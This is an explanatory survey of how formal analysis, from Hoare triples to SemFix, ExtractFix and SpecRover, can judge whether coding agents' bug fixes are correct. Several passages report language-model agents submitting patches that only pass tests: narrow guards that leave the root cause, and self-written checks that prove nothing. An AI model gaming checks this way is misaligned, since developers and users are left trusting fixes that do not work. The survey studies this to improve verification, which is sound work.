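# Formal Analysis for Trustworthy Bug Fixes by Coding Agents

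## What a correct bug fix is, and how coding agents search for one

A patch is a change to a program's source code meant to fix a bug. Programmers used to write nearly all patches, but coding agents now write many of them. A coding agent is a large language model that chooses and runs software tools, such as code search, an editor and a test runner, to finish a programming task. Some bugs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit, and a wrong patch for a vulnerability can do harm. Formal analysis is one way to decide which patches to trust. It uses logic to work out what a program does on all its inputs, including the ones nobody has tried.

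A patch is correct if it makes the program do what the people responsible for the code want, but this developer intent is mostly in their heads. *Trusted Automated Programming* (Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, 2025), the record of a January 2025 research meeting, reports that software engineers are reluctant to write formal descriptions of intent and that no such description exists for large systems. *Agentic AI for Software* (Roychoudhury, 2025) calls working out intent the core difficulty of software engineering.

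### Writing intent down

Developers usually have tests. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the answer its author expects. A specification instead explicitly states the required behaviour, and a formal specification does so in a language that a machine can check. Specifications consist of properties, each a single logical condition on a program's inputs, states or outputs. A precondition is a property that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is one that must be true when the code finishes.

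The usual notation for tying the two together is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

The triple means that if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every triple. Total correctness also requires C to finish, which takes a separate argument to show. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) uses the weaker reading, partial correctness, which doesn't require that argument.

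For a function `larger(a, b)` that should return the larger of two whole numbers, P is that a and b are whole numbers, and Q is that the result r satisfies r ≥ a and r ≥ b, and equals a or b. If Q contained only the two inequalities, a function that returned |a| + |b| would satisfy the specification, and if it contained only the last condition, so would a function that always returned a. A specification can therefore be true of the intended program and also of wrong programs. A faithful specification covers all the behaviour the task requires.

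### Plausible patches and correct ones

Suppose `larger` has a bug and always returns a. The developer has three tests: `larger(3, 5)` should give 5, `larger(7, 2)` should give 7, and `larger(4, 4)` should give 4. Only the test on 3 and 5 fails. Here is a patch after which all three pass:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a == 3 and b == 5:
        return 5
    return a
```

The patch does not fix the bug, since `larger(1, 9)` still returns 1. It is still plausible, which in this field means only that it passes the available checks. A correct patch does what the developer intended on every input that matters, so here it must compare `a` with `b`. A patch that satisfies the supplied tests but not the intent behind them is overfitting. *ComPass* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition of correctness, counting a plausible patch as correct only if it is equivalent in meaning to the fix the developer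 intended.

A fourth test on 1 and 9 would expose this patch, but other wrong patches could still pass. For any finite list of tests, there is a function that looks up the listed answers and returns anything elsewhere. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) treats this as a limit on automated program repair in general, arguing that without a full specification, tests are only a partial check and overfitting is to be expected.

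*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) documented overfitting in two repair tools by building patches with one set of tests and judging them with another. Patches written by language models can still overfit. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude, Anthropic's model, for a bug known as Chart-17, in code that was supposed to copy an object. The patch added a narrow rule that may avoid the failure seen on one call, `createCopy(0, -1)`, but left the copying itself wrong.

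How often this happens depends on the model and the tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had language models write both patches and tests for 449 reported issues in Python projects, then ran the developers' own tests, which the models had not seen. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%. Both models are old, and a stronger model may well do better. The developers' tests can also miss errors, so some of the patches that passed them may be wrong too.

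*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) lists the grounds researchers use to judge whether a patch is correct: a match with the developer's own fix, a failed test, or a person's review. A patch that passes every test but that nobody has reviewed has no established label. More testing can show that a patch is wrong, but it can never show that the patch is right.

A correct fix can be recorded as a failure. Models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and when that fix lies entirely within the code the model replaced, the copy must pass the tests. In one archive of results, Nafis found that 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failing, compared with 2.5% for another model, RepairLLaMA, on the same bugs. The software that ran the tests was at fault. Errors of this kind carry over into published repair rates.

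### The repair loop

Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, describe a software agent as a wrapper around one or more language models, with access to tools and with some freedom to plan its own work. The degree of freedom varies. In their survey of 66 repair systems, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, separate workflows in which a designer has fixed the order of steps from agents in which the model picks the next step as it goes. The steps themselves are much the same:

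1. The agent reads the report. For an ordinary bug this is usually a few paragraphs of prose from a user; for a vulnerability it may be a crash log and the input that caused the crash.
2. It searches the code, often starting from the functions and classes that the report names and moving on to the code connected with them.
3. It edits one or more files.
4. It builds the program, which catches edits that do not compile.
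5. It runs tests: the project's existing ones, and often a script of its own that tries to reproduce the bug.
6. It revises. The error messages and test results go back to the model, which searches or edits again until it submits a patch or exhausts its budget.

In logs of real runs, coding agents backtrack a good deal. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) breaks such logs into coded steps, with separate symbols for a clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error, an edit that causes an import error, and a return to a file the agent has already changed.

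Much of a coding agent's work is reading. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether agents can find bugs as well as fix them. Reading made up 52.5% of actions for one model, Opus, and 35.9% for another, Terra. Agents found relevant files more often than they fixed bugs. Depending on the model, they opened at least one relevant file for 23.4% to 38.5% of the bugs, edited one for 6.0% to 21.5%, and resolved 1.3% to 5.0%. These are not general success rates, because an agent that starts from a good bug report has an easier task. But among the bugs where an agent edited every relevant file, most still went unresolved, so better search alone will not solve the problem.

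An agent's passing tests don't always show that the bug is fixed. Suppose a program has a bug in how it formats dates for different countries. The agent edits the code, then writes a test that checks only whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit. Xu and Wu (2026) give this example in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* and measure how common the pattern is with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks. They took each check that the agent ran after its first edit and reran it on the original buggy code and on the developer's fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about whether the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than such checks. The patch may still be correct in these cases, but the passing tests are not evidence that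 it is.

More rounds of revision do not solve the problem either. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made models keep revising their repairs to 30 short programming exercises, even when the current version already worked. After one revision 82.0% of the programs were correct, and after two only 67.3%, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. The models were therefore breaking programs they had already fixed. The exercises were small and the revisions were forced, and the same researchers' experiments on 24 bugs in full repositories produced no statistically significant effects. Still, an agent needs some way to recognise a correct patch when it has one, which more attempts do not provide.

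Revising against a weak test can also make matters worse. Ahmed and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet rework patches that had failed the generated tests. Of the 22 reworked patches that then passed, 14 failed the developers' hidden tests.

### Tools for examining a program

Several older techniques from software engineering can give an agent, or the person checking its work, better evidence than a handful of tests.

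Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of values and records, for each path through the code, which inputs follow it and what the program returns. On the patched `larger`, it finds one path for the pair (3, 5), which returns 5, and one for all other pairs, which returns a. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula and, if so, returns an example. Given the formula "the pair is not (3, 5), and b is greater than a", it might return a = 0 and b = 1, for which the patch gives the wrong answer.

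Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for failures. These are usually crashes because, as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, checking for crashes doesn't require specifying what the program should do. Sanitizers are crash detectors compiled into the program. They stop it and report an error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, as soon as it occurs. Without them, the same error may silently corrupt data while the program keeps running. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers a vulnerability, often by crashing the program. Rerunning the PoC after a patch shows whether that one input still triggers the vulnerability.

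A property-based test generates many inputs that meet a precondition and checks that a stated property holds for each. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the test for a reciprocal function draws random non-zero numbers and checks that each number times the function's output is 1, within rounding error.

The choice of check matters more than the number of inputs. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes cannot find the bug in the special-cased `larger`, however many inputs it tries, because the function never crashes. A property-based test of the postcondition Q would probably expose the bug within a few tries. Some agents already combine these tools. For example, CodeMender, a security-patching agent that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in October, uses fuzzing and SMT solvers among other analyses before it passes a patch to a human reviewer.

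### Why security raises the stakes

A patch that works on nearly every input people actually type is a large improvement for an ordinary bug, but it may be no improvement for a vulnerability, because an attacker chooses the inputs and will look for the ones the patch missed. Suppose two parts of a program can both pass an overlong name to the same unsafe routine, and the patch adds a length check to only one of them. The PoC stops working and the tests pass, but an attacker can still exploit the routine through the other part.

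A patch can also hide a flaw without removing it, for instance by returning just before the reported crash. The maintainers then close the report and may stop looking for the cause. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports Google's account of a system that did this and built the exploits with no human involved. If a patch closed only one of several routes to a flaw, attackers could use it to help find the others.

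Deleting code is a crude and dangerous way to pass a test. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that 104 of 110 plausible patches from GenProg, an early repair tool, amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Some plausible patches in the study, which also covered two other tools, introduced new memory vulnerabilities.

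Language models write far better code than GenProg did, but their fixes still have related faults. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 on six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour intact. Both models had a low success rate by that standard. Their patches often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a guard that made the tests pass but left the root cause in place. The researchers chose complex cases, so the models may do better on routine vulnerabilities.

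Researchers agree that passing a test suite is not enough to show that a bug fix is correct, but they disagree about what would be. Some would derive properties that express the developer's intent and check every patch against them, while others want a machine-checked proof. Others expect it to be enough for strong agents to run the code and try to break their own patches. Still others doubt that any of these methods can replace asking a person what the code was meant to do.

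## Computing the condition a fix must meet from tests and crashes

GenProg and similar early repair tools worked by trial and error. They edited a program, ran its tests and kept any version that passed. SemFix, a tool from 2013, first computes a logical condition that the repaired line must satisfy, then builds an expression that satisfies it. The practical reason, according to Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013) in *SemFix*, is that GenProg looks for the right code elsewhere in the same program, so it can do little when that code isn't there. SemFix can use the condition to build an expression that isn't already in the program.

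SemFix and its successors predate coding agents, and none of the tools below uses a language model to write patches. They still show most clearly what a computed condition can and can't establish.

### From tests to a condition

Roychoudhury, who helped to design SemFix, explains the method in a 2026 talk with a function that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. The function comes with six tests:

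| Test | Expected answer | Sides (a, b, c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invalid | (−1, −1, −1) | passes |
| 2 | equilateral | (1, 1, 1) | passes |
| 3 | isosceles | (2, 2, 3) | passes |
| 4 | isosceles | (2, 3, 2) | passes |
| 5 | isosceles | (3, 2, 2) | fails |
| 6 | scalene | (2, 3, 4) | fails |

This code passes and fails exactly those tests:

```
def classify(a, b, c):
    if a <= 0 or b <= 0 or c <= 0:
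        return INVALID
    if a == b and b == c:
        return EQUILATERAL
    if a == b or b != c:        # the bug
        return ISOSCELES
    return SCALENE
```

SemFix starts by working out which line to change. It scores each line s with a formula from an earlier debugging tool, Tarantula:

suspicion(s) = F(s) / (F(s) + P(s))

Here F(s) is the share of failing tests that run the line, and P(s) is the share of passing tests that run it. Both failing tests and two of the four passing tests run the faulty condition, so it scores 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The last line, `return SCALENE`, scores 1 because the only test that runs it, test 5, fails. But no change to that line could make test 6 pass, because test 6 never runs it. The faulty condition has the next highest score.

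SemFix then replaces the suspicious condition with an unknown function, f(a, b, c). It runs each test normally up to that line, puts a symbol X in place of the condition's result, and continues by symbolic execution. On test 3 the program returns "isosceles" if X is true and "scalene" if X is false. The test expects "isosceles", so f(2,2,3) must be true. Tests 1 and 2 return before they reach the line, so they place no demand on f. The other four give:

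f(2,2,3) = f(2,3,2) = f(3,2,2) = true, and f(2,3,4) = false

The patch must satisfy this formula, since a replacement condition will pass all six tests if and only if it satisfies the formula.

The remaining step is to find f. Standard SMT solvers look for values, not functions, so SemFix turns the search for a function into a search for numbers. It supplies a set of parts, such as variables, constants and operators, and describes with numbers how the parts connect to one another. Once the solver has found numbers that satisfy the formula, they spell out an expression. SemFix tries constants alone, then adds comparisons, and only after that "and" and "or", so that it finds simple fixes before complicated ones. For the triangle, the right answer is:

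a == b or b == c or c == a

The condition `c != 4` also satisfies the formula, because c is 3, 2 and 2 in the cases where f must be true and 4 in the case where f must be false. A program with this patch passes every test but classifies a triangle with sides 5, 6 and 7 as isosceles. SemFix would probably reach something like `c != 4` before the correct condition, which is much more complex, because it tries single comparisons before it tries "or".

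The formula constrains f only on the triangles in the tests. Computing it makes the search faster and more flexible but adds no information about what the developer wanted. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in 2018 Lo, Le Goues and two co-authors confirmed that tools of this kind overfit in practice, as trial-and-error tools do.

That affects how to read the original evaluation, in which Nguyen and colleagues ran SemFix on 90 faulty versions of five programs. Most of the programs had a few hundred lines of code, and all the bugs were planted deliberately. With 50 tests and four minutes per version, SemFix repaired 48 versions and GenProg repaired 16. Of the 14 arithmetic bugs, SemFix repaired six and GenProg none. An excerpt from a collision-avoidance program shows how SemFix can repair such bugs. The tests required the unknown expression to be above 110 in one case, at most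 100 in another and above 60 in a third. The solver found `up_sep + 100`, which was correct and did not appear in the faulty code.

But the researchers counted a repair as successful if it passed the tests, so the 48 are only plausible patches. With only 10 tests, the number of repairs rose to 56. Fewer tests produce a condition that is easier to satisfy, so the higher repair rate doesn't show that the repairs were better.

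### Changing several lines together

SemFix can change only one expression, and 15 of its 42 failures needed a fix of more than one line. *Angelix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2016) extended the method to several expressions at once. One of its examples is a crash in GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line programs. The fix must stop the program from overwriting a variable and add a check on that variable before a later memory allocation. The check alone would not work, because the program would already have overwritten the value being checked.

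Angelix puts a separate unknown at each suspicious place. In the Coreutils example, the three unknowns are whether to overwrite the variable, what value to give it, and whether to allocate the memory. Symbolic execution then finds the paths on which a test passes, and a solver finds concrete values for the unknowns on each path, called angelic values. One test passes if the program skips the allocation and either skips the assignment or assigns 0. Another passes only if the program allocates the memory, with or without an assignment first. Angelix also records the values of the program's other variables at each suspicious place. It then looks for expressions that produce the angelic values from those variables, along at least one passing path for every test.

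This record stays small even when the program is large. DirectFix, an earlier tool from the same group, could also change several lines, but it translated the whole program into a formula. Angelix records only what happens at the suspicious places, which let it run on Wireshark, a network analyser with 2.8 million lines of code. It may miss some repairs because it collects only a sample of the values that would work.

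Many sets of expressions may fit the record, and Angelix chooses the one that changes the original code least. In the image library LibTIFF, a condition contained the test `nstrips > 1`. Angelix changed the 1 to a 2, the same fix the developers made. SPR, another repair tool, added `&& !(1)` to the end of the condition, which made it always false and disabled the code it guarded. Both patches passed the tests. Preferring small changes is a guess about what the developer wants. It is often a good guess, since most of a program is usually right, but the tests don't show that it is correct.

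Mechtaev and colleagues tried Angelix on 82 real defects in five large programs. It repaired 28, taking about half an hour each on average. The researchers checked correctness by comparing the patches with the developers' own fixes. Ten of the 28 were equivalent, and six deleted functionality, compared with 13 of SPR's 31 repairs. Angelix cannot add a new statement or variable, and by the researchers' count only 32 of the 82 defects had a fix it could express. The researchers also told the tool which source files contained the bugs.

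The same paper reports a repair of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. The server copied back as many bytes as a request claimed to contain, without checking the claim. Angelix added the condition that the claimed length plus 18 must be less than the length of the received record. The developers' patch rejects a request if the claimed length plus 19 exceeds the record's length. For whole numbers, the two checks set the same limit. But Mechtaev and colleagues had added four tests to cover missing corner cases, and someone repairing an unfamiliar vulnerability might not know which cases to add.

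### From a crash to a condition

A newly found vulnerability often comes with a PoC and few other useful tests. *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes ExtractFix, a tool for this situation that needs only one crashing input. A crash is useful because it breaks a rule that applies to every input, such as not writing past the end of a buffer, while a test gives the right answer only for its own input.

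When a sanitizer stops the program, ExtractFix looks up the type of error in a short list of templates and fills in the names of the program's own variables. The result is a condition that must always hold at the point of the crash:

| Error | Condition that rules it out |
|---|---|
| The developer's own assertion C fails | C |
| The program reads or writes outside a block of memory | The whole access lies inside the block |
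| Arithmetic overflows | The exact result fits between the smallest and largest values of its type |
| The program divides by b when b is 0 | b ≠ 0 |
| The program uses a pointer p that is null | p ≠ 0 |
| The program copies s bytes between overlapping regions that start at p and q | p + s ≤ q or q + s ≤ p |

The best place for a fix may be well before the crash. To find it, ExtractFix looks for statements that can affect the condition and lie on every path to the crash. It can't compare passing and failing tests as SemFix does, because it has only one failing input. After choosing a statement, it has to translate the condition at the crash into a condition at that statement.

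The translated condition is the weakest precondition. For code C and a postcondition Q, it is the least restrictive P for which the triple {P} C {Q} holds. Take a buffer with 16 cells, numbered from 0 to 15, and this code:

```
k = 2*n + 1
buffer[k] = value
```

The write is safe if 0 ≤ k ≤ 15. To carry this condition back over the assignment, replace k with the expression that the program assigns to it:

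0 ≤ 2n + 1 ≤ 15

Subtracting 1 and halving gives −0.5 ≤ n ≤ 7. Since n is a whole number, the weakest precondition is 0 ≤ n ≤ 7, which excludes only the inputs that cause the error. A stricter condition, such as n = 0, would also keep the write inside the buffer, but it would reject seven harmless values.

If the code branches, the condition carried back has a case for each path. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a program sets y to x + 1 if i > 0 and to x − 1 otherwise, and the final condition is y > 5. Working backwards turns this into "if i > 0 then x > 4, and if i ≤ 0 then x > 6". ExtractFix instead runs the code between the two places forwards, using symbols as values, and substitutes the results into the final condition. This gives the same answer as working backwards for programs whose behaviour depends only on their inputs.

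Now suppose that the PoC for the buffer uses n = 50, so that the program writes to cell 101. Here is a patch that stops it:

```
if n == 50:
    return
```

ExtractFix checks a candidate by having an SMT solver search for an input that gets past the patch and still breaks the condition. Here the formula is "n ≠ 50, and n is less than 0 or greater than 7". One solution is n = 8, for which the program writes to cell 17. This refutes the patch, and every later candidate must also handle n = 8. The next candidate might return whenever n > 7. If n can be negative, n = −1 refutes that patch too, because k is then −1. If a patch returns whenever n < 0 or n > 7, the solver finds no counterexample. Because the formula covers every possible n, this proves that the write stays inside the buffer.

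This loop of proposing, refuting and proposing again is called counterexample-guided synthesis, and it gives a much stronger result than rerunning the PoC. Gao and colleagues studied a bug in Coreutils that shows the difference. A loop copied a pattern into a buffer, and for a buffer of size 13 the last copy overlapped its own source. Fix2Fit, a tool that relied on tests, changed the loop so that it handled size 13 but still failed on size 7. ExtractFix derived the condition size ≤ 2i, where i is the position the loop had reached, and changed a `<` to `<=`, as the developers had done.

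### What the crash leaves open

The condition 0 ≤ n ≤ 7 determines when the write is safe, but not what the program should do when n is 8. The patch above returns early. A developer could instead enlarge the buffer to 18 cells, which makes n = 8 safe. If the program is supposed to support nine items, numbered from 0 to 8, the early return breaks a legitimate use and the larger buffer is the right fix. If eight is the maximum, then n = 8 is bad input and the program should reject it, perhaps with an error message. The formula for k might also be wrong, in which case the fix is to correct it. All of these fixes prevent the crash, so the crash alone is not enough to choose between them.

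The crash condition also allows a patch that never writes to the buffer. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in the Coreutils bug, where replacing the loop's condition with the constant 1 (always true) also satisfies the formula. Like Angelix, ExtractFix deals with this by preferring patches close to the original code.

That preference fell short on a vulnerability in LibTIFF. The program shifted 1 left by a number of places read from the image file, and the result overflowed if that number was 63 or more. ExtractFix added a check that rejects values of 63 or more, while the developers' fix rejects everything above 16. The two patched programs therefore behave differently for values from 17 to 62, although neither overflows. Gao and colleagues counted the ExtractFix patch as plausible but not correct. They note that it fixes the overflow completely, and attribute the mismatch to the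 tool's limited information about the developers' intent.

In the full evaluation, ExtractFix derived a correct condition for 43 of 56 vulnerabilities and produced a patch for each. Of these patches, 28 were equivalent to the developers' fixes. Fix2Fit, the best of three rival tools, produced 11 equivalent patches, and Angelix produced 5, although it could not run on some of the programs. On the 30 vulnerabilities for which few tests were available, ExtractFix produced 16 correct patches and Angelix produced none. This is good evidence that a crash condition is a better guide to a fix than a small test suite. But the researchers chose vulnerabilities of the types that the templates cover, and 15 of the 43 patches still differed from what the developers wanted or fixed only part of the problem. A patch that prevents a crash may also leave the underlying flaw in place.

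### Safety properties and shrinking pools of patches

Senx, an earlier tool, also starts from a rule that every run of the program should obey. Huang, Lie and colleagues argue in *Using Safety Properties to Generate Vulnerability Patches* (2019) that most repair tools only approximate the property they need, because they infer it from examples. Senx instead uses safety properties that people have written in advance for a whole class of vulnerability. It covers buffer overflows, integer overflows and bad casts, in which a program treats data as the wrong type. Huang and Lie believe the approach could extend to any class for which someone can state a safety property.

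Huang and colleagues report that Senx generated patches for 32 of 42 real vulnerabilities. According to Gao and colleagues, whose tool competes with Senx, it usually inserts a simple check at or near the crash location and doesn't carry the condition back to an earlier point. In the buffer example, it would check k just before the write. This protects the buffer as well as checking n does, but by then the program may have done other work on the assumption that n was valid.

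Concolic program repair narrows down a large set of candidate patches as it explores more inputs. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool runs the program on a concrete input, records a symbolic formula for the path it took, and then alters the formula to find an input that takes a different path. *Concolic Program Repair* (Shariffdeen, Noller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a division by x × y in LibTIFF, which crashes if either number is 0. The known crashing input has x = 7 and y = 0. The tool starts with 69 patches that stop this crash by making the function return early under some condition, such as "x is at least 5" or "y is less than 3".

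The tool then checks the patches against whole groups of inputs. Among inputs with x above 3 and y at most 5, a solver finds x = 4 and y = 0, which gets past the patch "x is at least 5" and still crashes the program. Checking that group leaves 46 patches, the next leaves 12, and the one after that leaves only the correct patch, "x is 0 or y is 0". The search can stop at any time, and the longer it runs, the fewer wrong patches should remain. The researchers simplified the groups for this example, and real cases are less tidy. In tests on 30 vulnerabilities, the tool cut the number of candidate patches by as much as 74%, but in many cases it removed none.

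The most useful result from this work may be the comparison with a plain counterexample-guided loop, which Shariffdeen and colleagues also built. The loop stops at a patch once it can find no violation on the paths it has explored. It produced no patch equivalent to the developers' fix. It often chose a condition that was always true or always false, which in effect deleted code. Such a patch satisfies the safety condition, so checking against that condition can't remove it. The concolic tool can't remove these patches either, but it ranks them lower if they change the path the program takes on many inputs. With that ranking, the correct patch came first in 7 of the 30 cases and in the top ten in 20. A user still had to supply the safety condition and the location of the fix.

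### Limits of scale and expressiveness

The number of paths in symbolic execution can double with every branch, so twenty independent branches in a row give more than a million paths. A loop with no fixed limit can add another path each time it repeats. All of these tools therefore restrict what they examine. SemFix and Angelix put symbols only at suspicious places. ExtractFix analyses only the code between the fix and the crash, an average distance of about six lines in its evaluation.

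This restriction let ExtractFix handle FFmpeg, a video program with 617,000 lines, but it weakens the guarantee. ExtractFix follows loops only up to a set number of repetitions. If the crash occurs only after more repetitions, the computed precondition is incomplete, and a patch can satisfy it without preventing the crash. Gao and colleagues give this as one cause of ExtractFix's incorrect patches. The proof for the buffer did not have this gap, because the code between the patch and the write had no loop.

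An independent comparison was less favourable than the tools' own evaluations. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested seven vulnerability-repair tools on 144 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Tools that analyse a program's semantics produced better patches than tools trained on past fixes. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that the semantics-based tools' plausible patches did not fix the vulnerabilities, though they could help a developer fix them. The review covered work published up to 2024, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would compare.

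The templates also limit these methods because they describe only errors that are wrong in any program, such as dividing by zero. They can't describe a web application that shows one customer another customer's invoices, because nothing crashes and the same code might be right in a different application. A suitable test would expose that bug, but someone would first have to know what to test. In Roychoudhury's account of how the field has changed since 2013, written problem reports have replaced tests as the source of intent, and language models have replaced both symbolic execution and synthesis.

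## Inferring what the developer intended from reports, documentation and code

If a web application shows customers one another's invoices, the developers are likely to learn of the bug from a customer's report, which programmers call an issue. Roychoudhury and several colleagues have built coding agents on the idea that an issue, together with the code and documentation, usually contains enough information about the developer's intent to guide a fix.

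Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024) observe in *SpecRover* that a program usually passes its own tests when somebody reports a bug. Those tests can show that a patch breaks something else, but they rarely describe the missing behaviour. An issue often describes it, and in more general terms. For example, "Dates before 1900 come out wrong" covers far more inputs than a test on one date. Ruan et al. call tests precise but incomplete, and issue text ambiguous but often richer.

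Function names and the behaviour of similar functions also indicate what the developer intended. Roychoudhury argues that human engineers infer the intended behaviour as they read, mostly without noticing, but that an agent with a command line and a web browser must also analyse the program to do the same. He draws this lesson from tools like SemFix, which tried to generalise from tests instead of just satisfying them.

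Researchers at a 2026 roundtable expect agents to infer both tests and formal specifications from documentation, code and issues, according to *Skills for the future software profession* (2026). They think this will become a more fundamental challenge than searching for proofs. They leave it to developers to judge whether the inferred tests and specifications match what users want.

An agent can fail to infer the developer's intent because the sources don't contain it, or because the agent misreads them even when they do.

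### Searching the program's structure

AutoCodeRover was one of the first agents to take this approach. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes the agent's code search as a way to infer a specification from the program's structure. The search works on an abstract syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts such as classes, methods and statements. The language model can request a class, a method within a class, or a snippet of code. A request for a class returns only its outline, so the model doesn't have to read thousands of lines. After each round, the model decides whether to search again or move on to a patch.

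One issue concerned Django, a web framework. The person who filed it wanted an error message to include the invalid value a user had chosen in a form, and named the class `ModelChoiceField`. AutoCodeRover looked up this class and a related one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and found that the related class already included the invalid value in its message. It then changed the method that raised the error in `ModelChoiceField` to do the same. The patch passed the developers' tests. The related class served as a specification because it showed how Django's developers had handled the same situation.

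With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 19% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from Python projects. That was a good score in early 2024 but is now outdated. On the issues that both AutoCodeRover and Devin, an early commercial rival, attempted, AutoCodeRover resolved 12.6% in a single run and Devin 13.9%. AutoCodeRover scored higher only when Zhang and Fan counted the best of three runs. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) nonetheless attributes AutoCodeRover's advantage over Devin largely to its attention to intent.

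A patch can overfit to an issue, much as it can overfit to a test. Over three runs, AutoCodeRover produced plausible patches for 78 issues in SWE-bench Lite, and Zhang and Fan judged 51 of them correct after comparing them with the developers' fixes. Some patches were wrong because the person who filed the issue had suggested a fix that misled the model. Others fixed only the case mentioned in the issue, while the developers also fixed similar ones.

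AutoCodeRover is now part of SonarQube, a widely used tool that looks for bugs and vulnerabilities, where it tries to fix the problems found. Roychoudhury, who advises the company behind SonarQube, sees this as a sign that such agents can support critical code, but he gives no figures for how often the fixes are correct.

### Four ways to write intent down

AutoCodeRover goes straight from its search to a patch, so there is no separate statement of intent for anyone to inspect. Later systems produce one, and its form determines how well a machine can check a patch against it. Here is the intent behind the function `larger` in four forms, from the hardest to check to the easiest:

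| Form | Intent | What a machine can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Return the larger of the two numbers. | It can't run the text, so a person or a language model must compare it with the patch. |
| Scenario | Given the numbers 1 and 9, when a program calls `larger`, then the result is 9. | Run this one case. |
| Property-based test | For random a and b, check that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. | Run as many cases as time allows. |
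| Logical formula | r ≥ a and r ≥ b and (r = a or r = b) | Evaluate it whenever the program runs or, for suitable code, try to prove it for every a and b. |

Stating the intended behavior in a form that is easier to check does not make it more likely to be correct. If an agent wrongly concludes that `larger` should return the smaller number, it can write that mistake in any of the four forms, and checking against the formula will enforce it most strictly.

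### Prose summaries and plans

SpecRover, the successor to AutoCodeRover, describes intent in prose. Whenever its search reaches a function, the model summarises how that function should behave to resolve the issue. This helps because an issue usually describes the behaviour of the whole program, while a patch changes particular functions.

In one example, the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed when a user compared two lists of text labels. SpecRover traced the crash to a function that tried to convert the labels to numbers, and wrote that the function should skip the conversion for text that isn't numeric. Its first patch fixed only one of the two places where the function attempted the conversion. A reviewer agent rejected that patch, and SpecRover then fixed the other place.

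SpecRover can also start from a vulnerability. Ruan and colleagues gave it the crash report from a PoC for a buffer overflow in the Linux kernel's networking code. The report contained little more than the error type and the function calls that led to it. SpecRover inferred that the function should check the size of the message and the length of a key before copying any data, and it wrote a patch that the researchers judged correct. It stated the inferred condition in a paragraph of English, which a solver can't use. ExtractFix derives the same sort of condition from a crash, but expresses it as a formula and builds a patch that satisfies it.

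Ruan and colleagues checked the summaries' accuracy by comparing them with the titles that developers had given to their own fixes. The two expressed similar intent in 72 of 101 cases (71%). This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers left out issues for which SpecRover and the developers had patched different methods, and a one-sentence title leaves little room for disagreement.

SpecRover resolved 31% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and a later version reached 37.3% that November. These scores are also out of date, and they don't isolate the value of the summaries, because SpecRover ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model than the GPT-4 used for AutoCodeRover's 19%. Moatless Tools, another agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 26.7%, so the better model may account for much of the improvement.

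*BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more recent system that produces a longer and more structured statement of intent. The paper describes the system as an addition to existing repair agents. BRIEF writes a plan, and the agent then produces the patch in its usual way.

BRIEF needs to know in advance which method is buggy. It then collects an evidence bundle from three sources: documentation, including comments in the code; failing tests and their error messages; and the code around the method. A language model turns the bundle into a repair plan with seven parts. The researchers illustrate it with a bug in Apache Commons CLI, a Java library that reads command-line options. Some options belong to a group from which a user may choose only one. The library also reads options from stored settings, and there it failed to check whether the user had already chosen another option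 from the same group. In outline, the plan was:

| Part of the plan | Content for this bug |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Reading the stored settings should leave an earlier choice from a group in place. |
| Documentation constraints | According to a comment in the code, the method should check for an earlier choice from the group. |
| Code violations | The method has no such check, so a conflicting option gets through. |
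| Test expectations | If the user chose option a and the settings contain option b, the library should not raise an "already selected" error. |
| Rules | A stored setting must not select a second option from a group. |
| Fix targets | The point just after the method looks up the option. |
| Fix direction | Add the missing check. |

RepairAgent, one of the two repair agents in the study, ran out of attempts on this bug when it worked alone, but fixed it with the plan.

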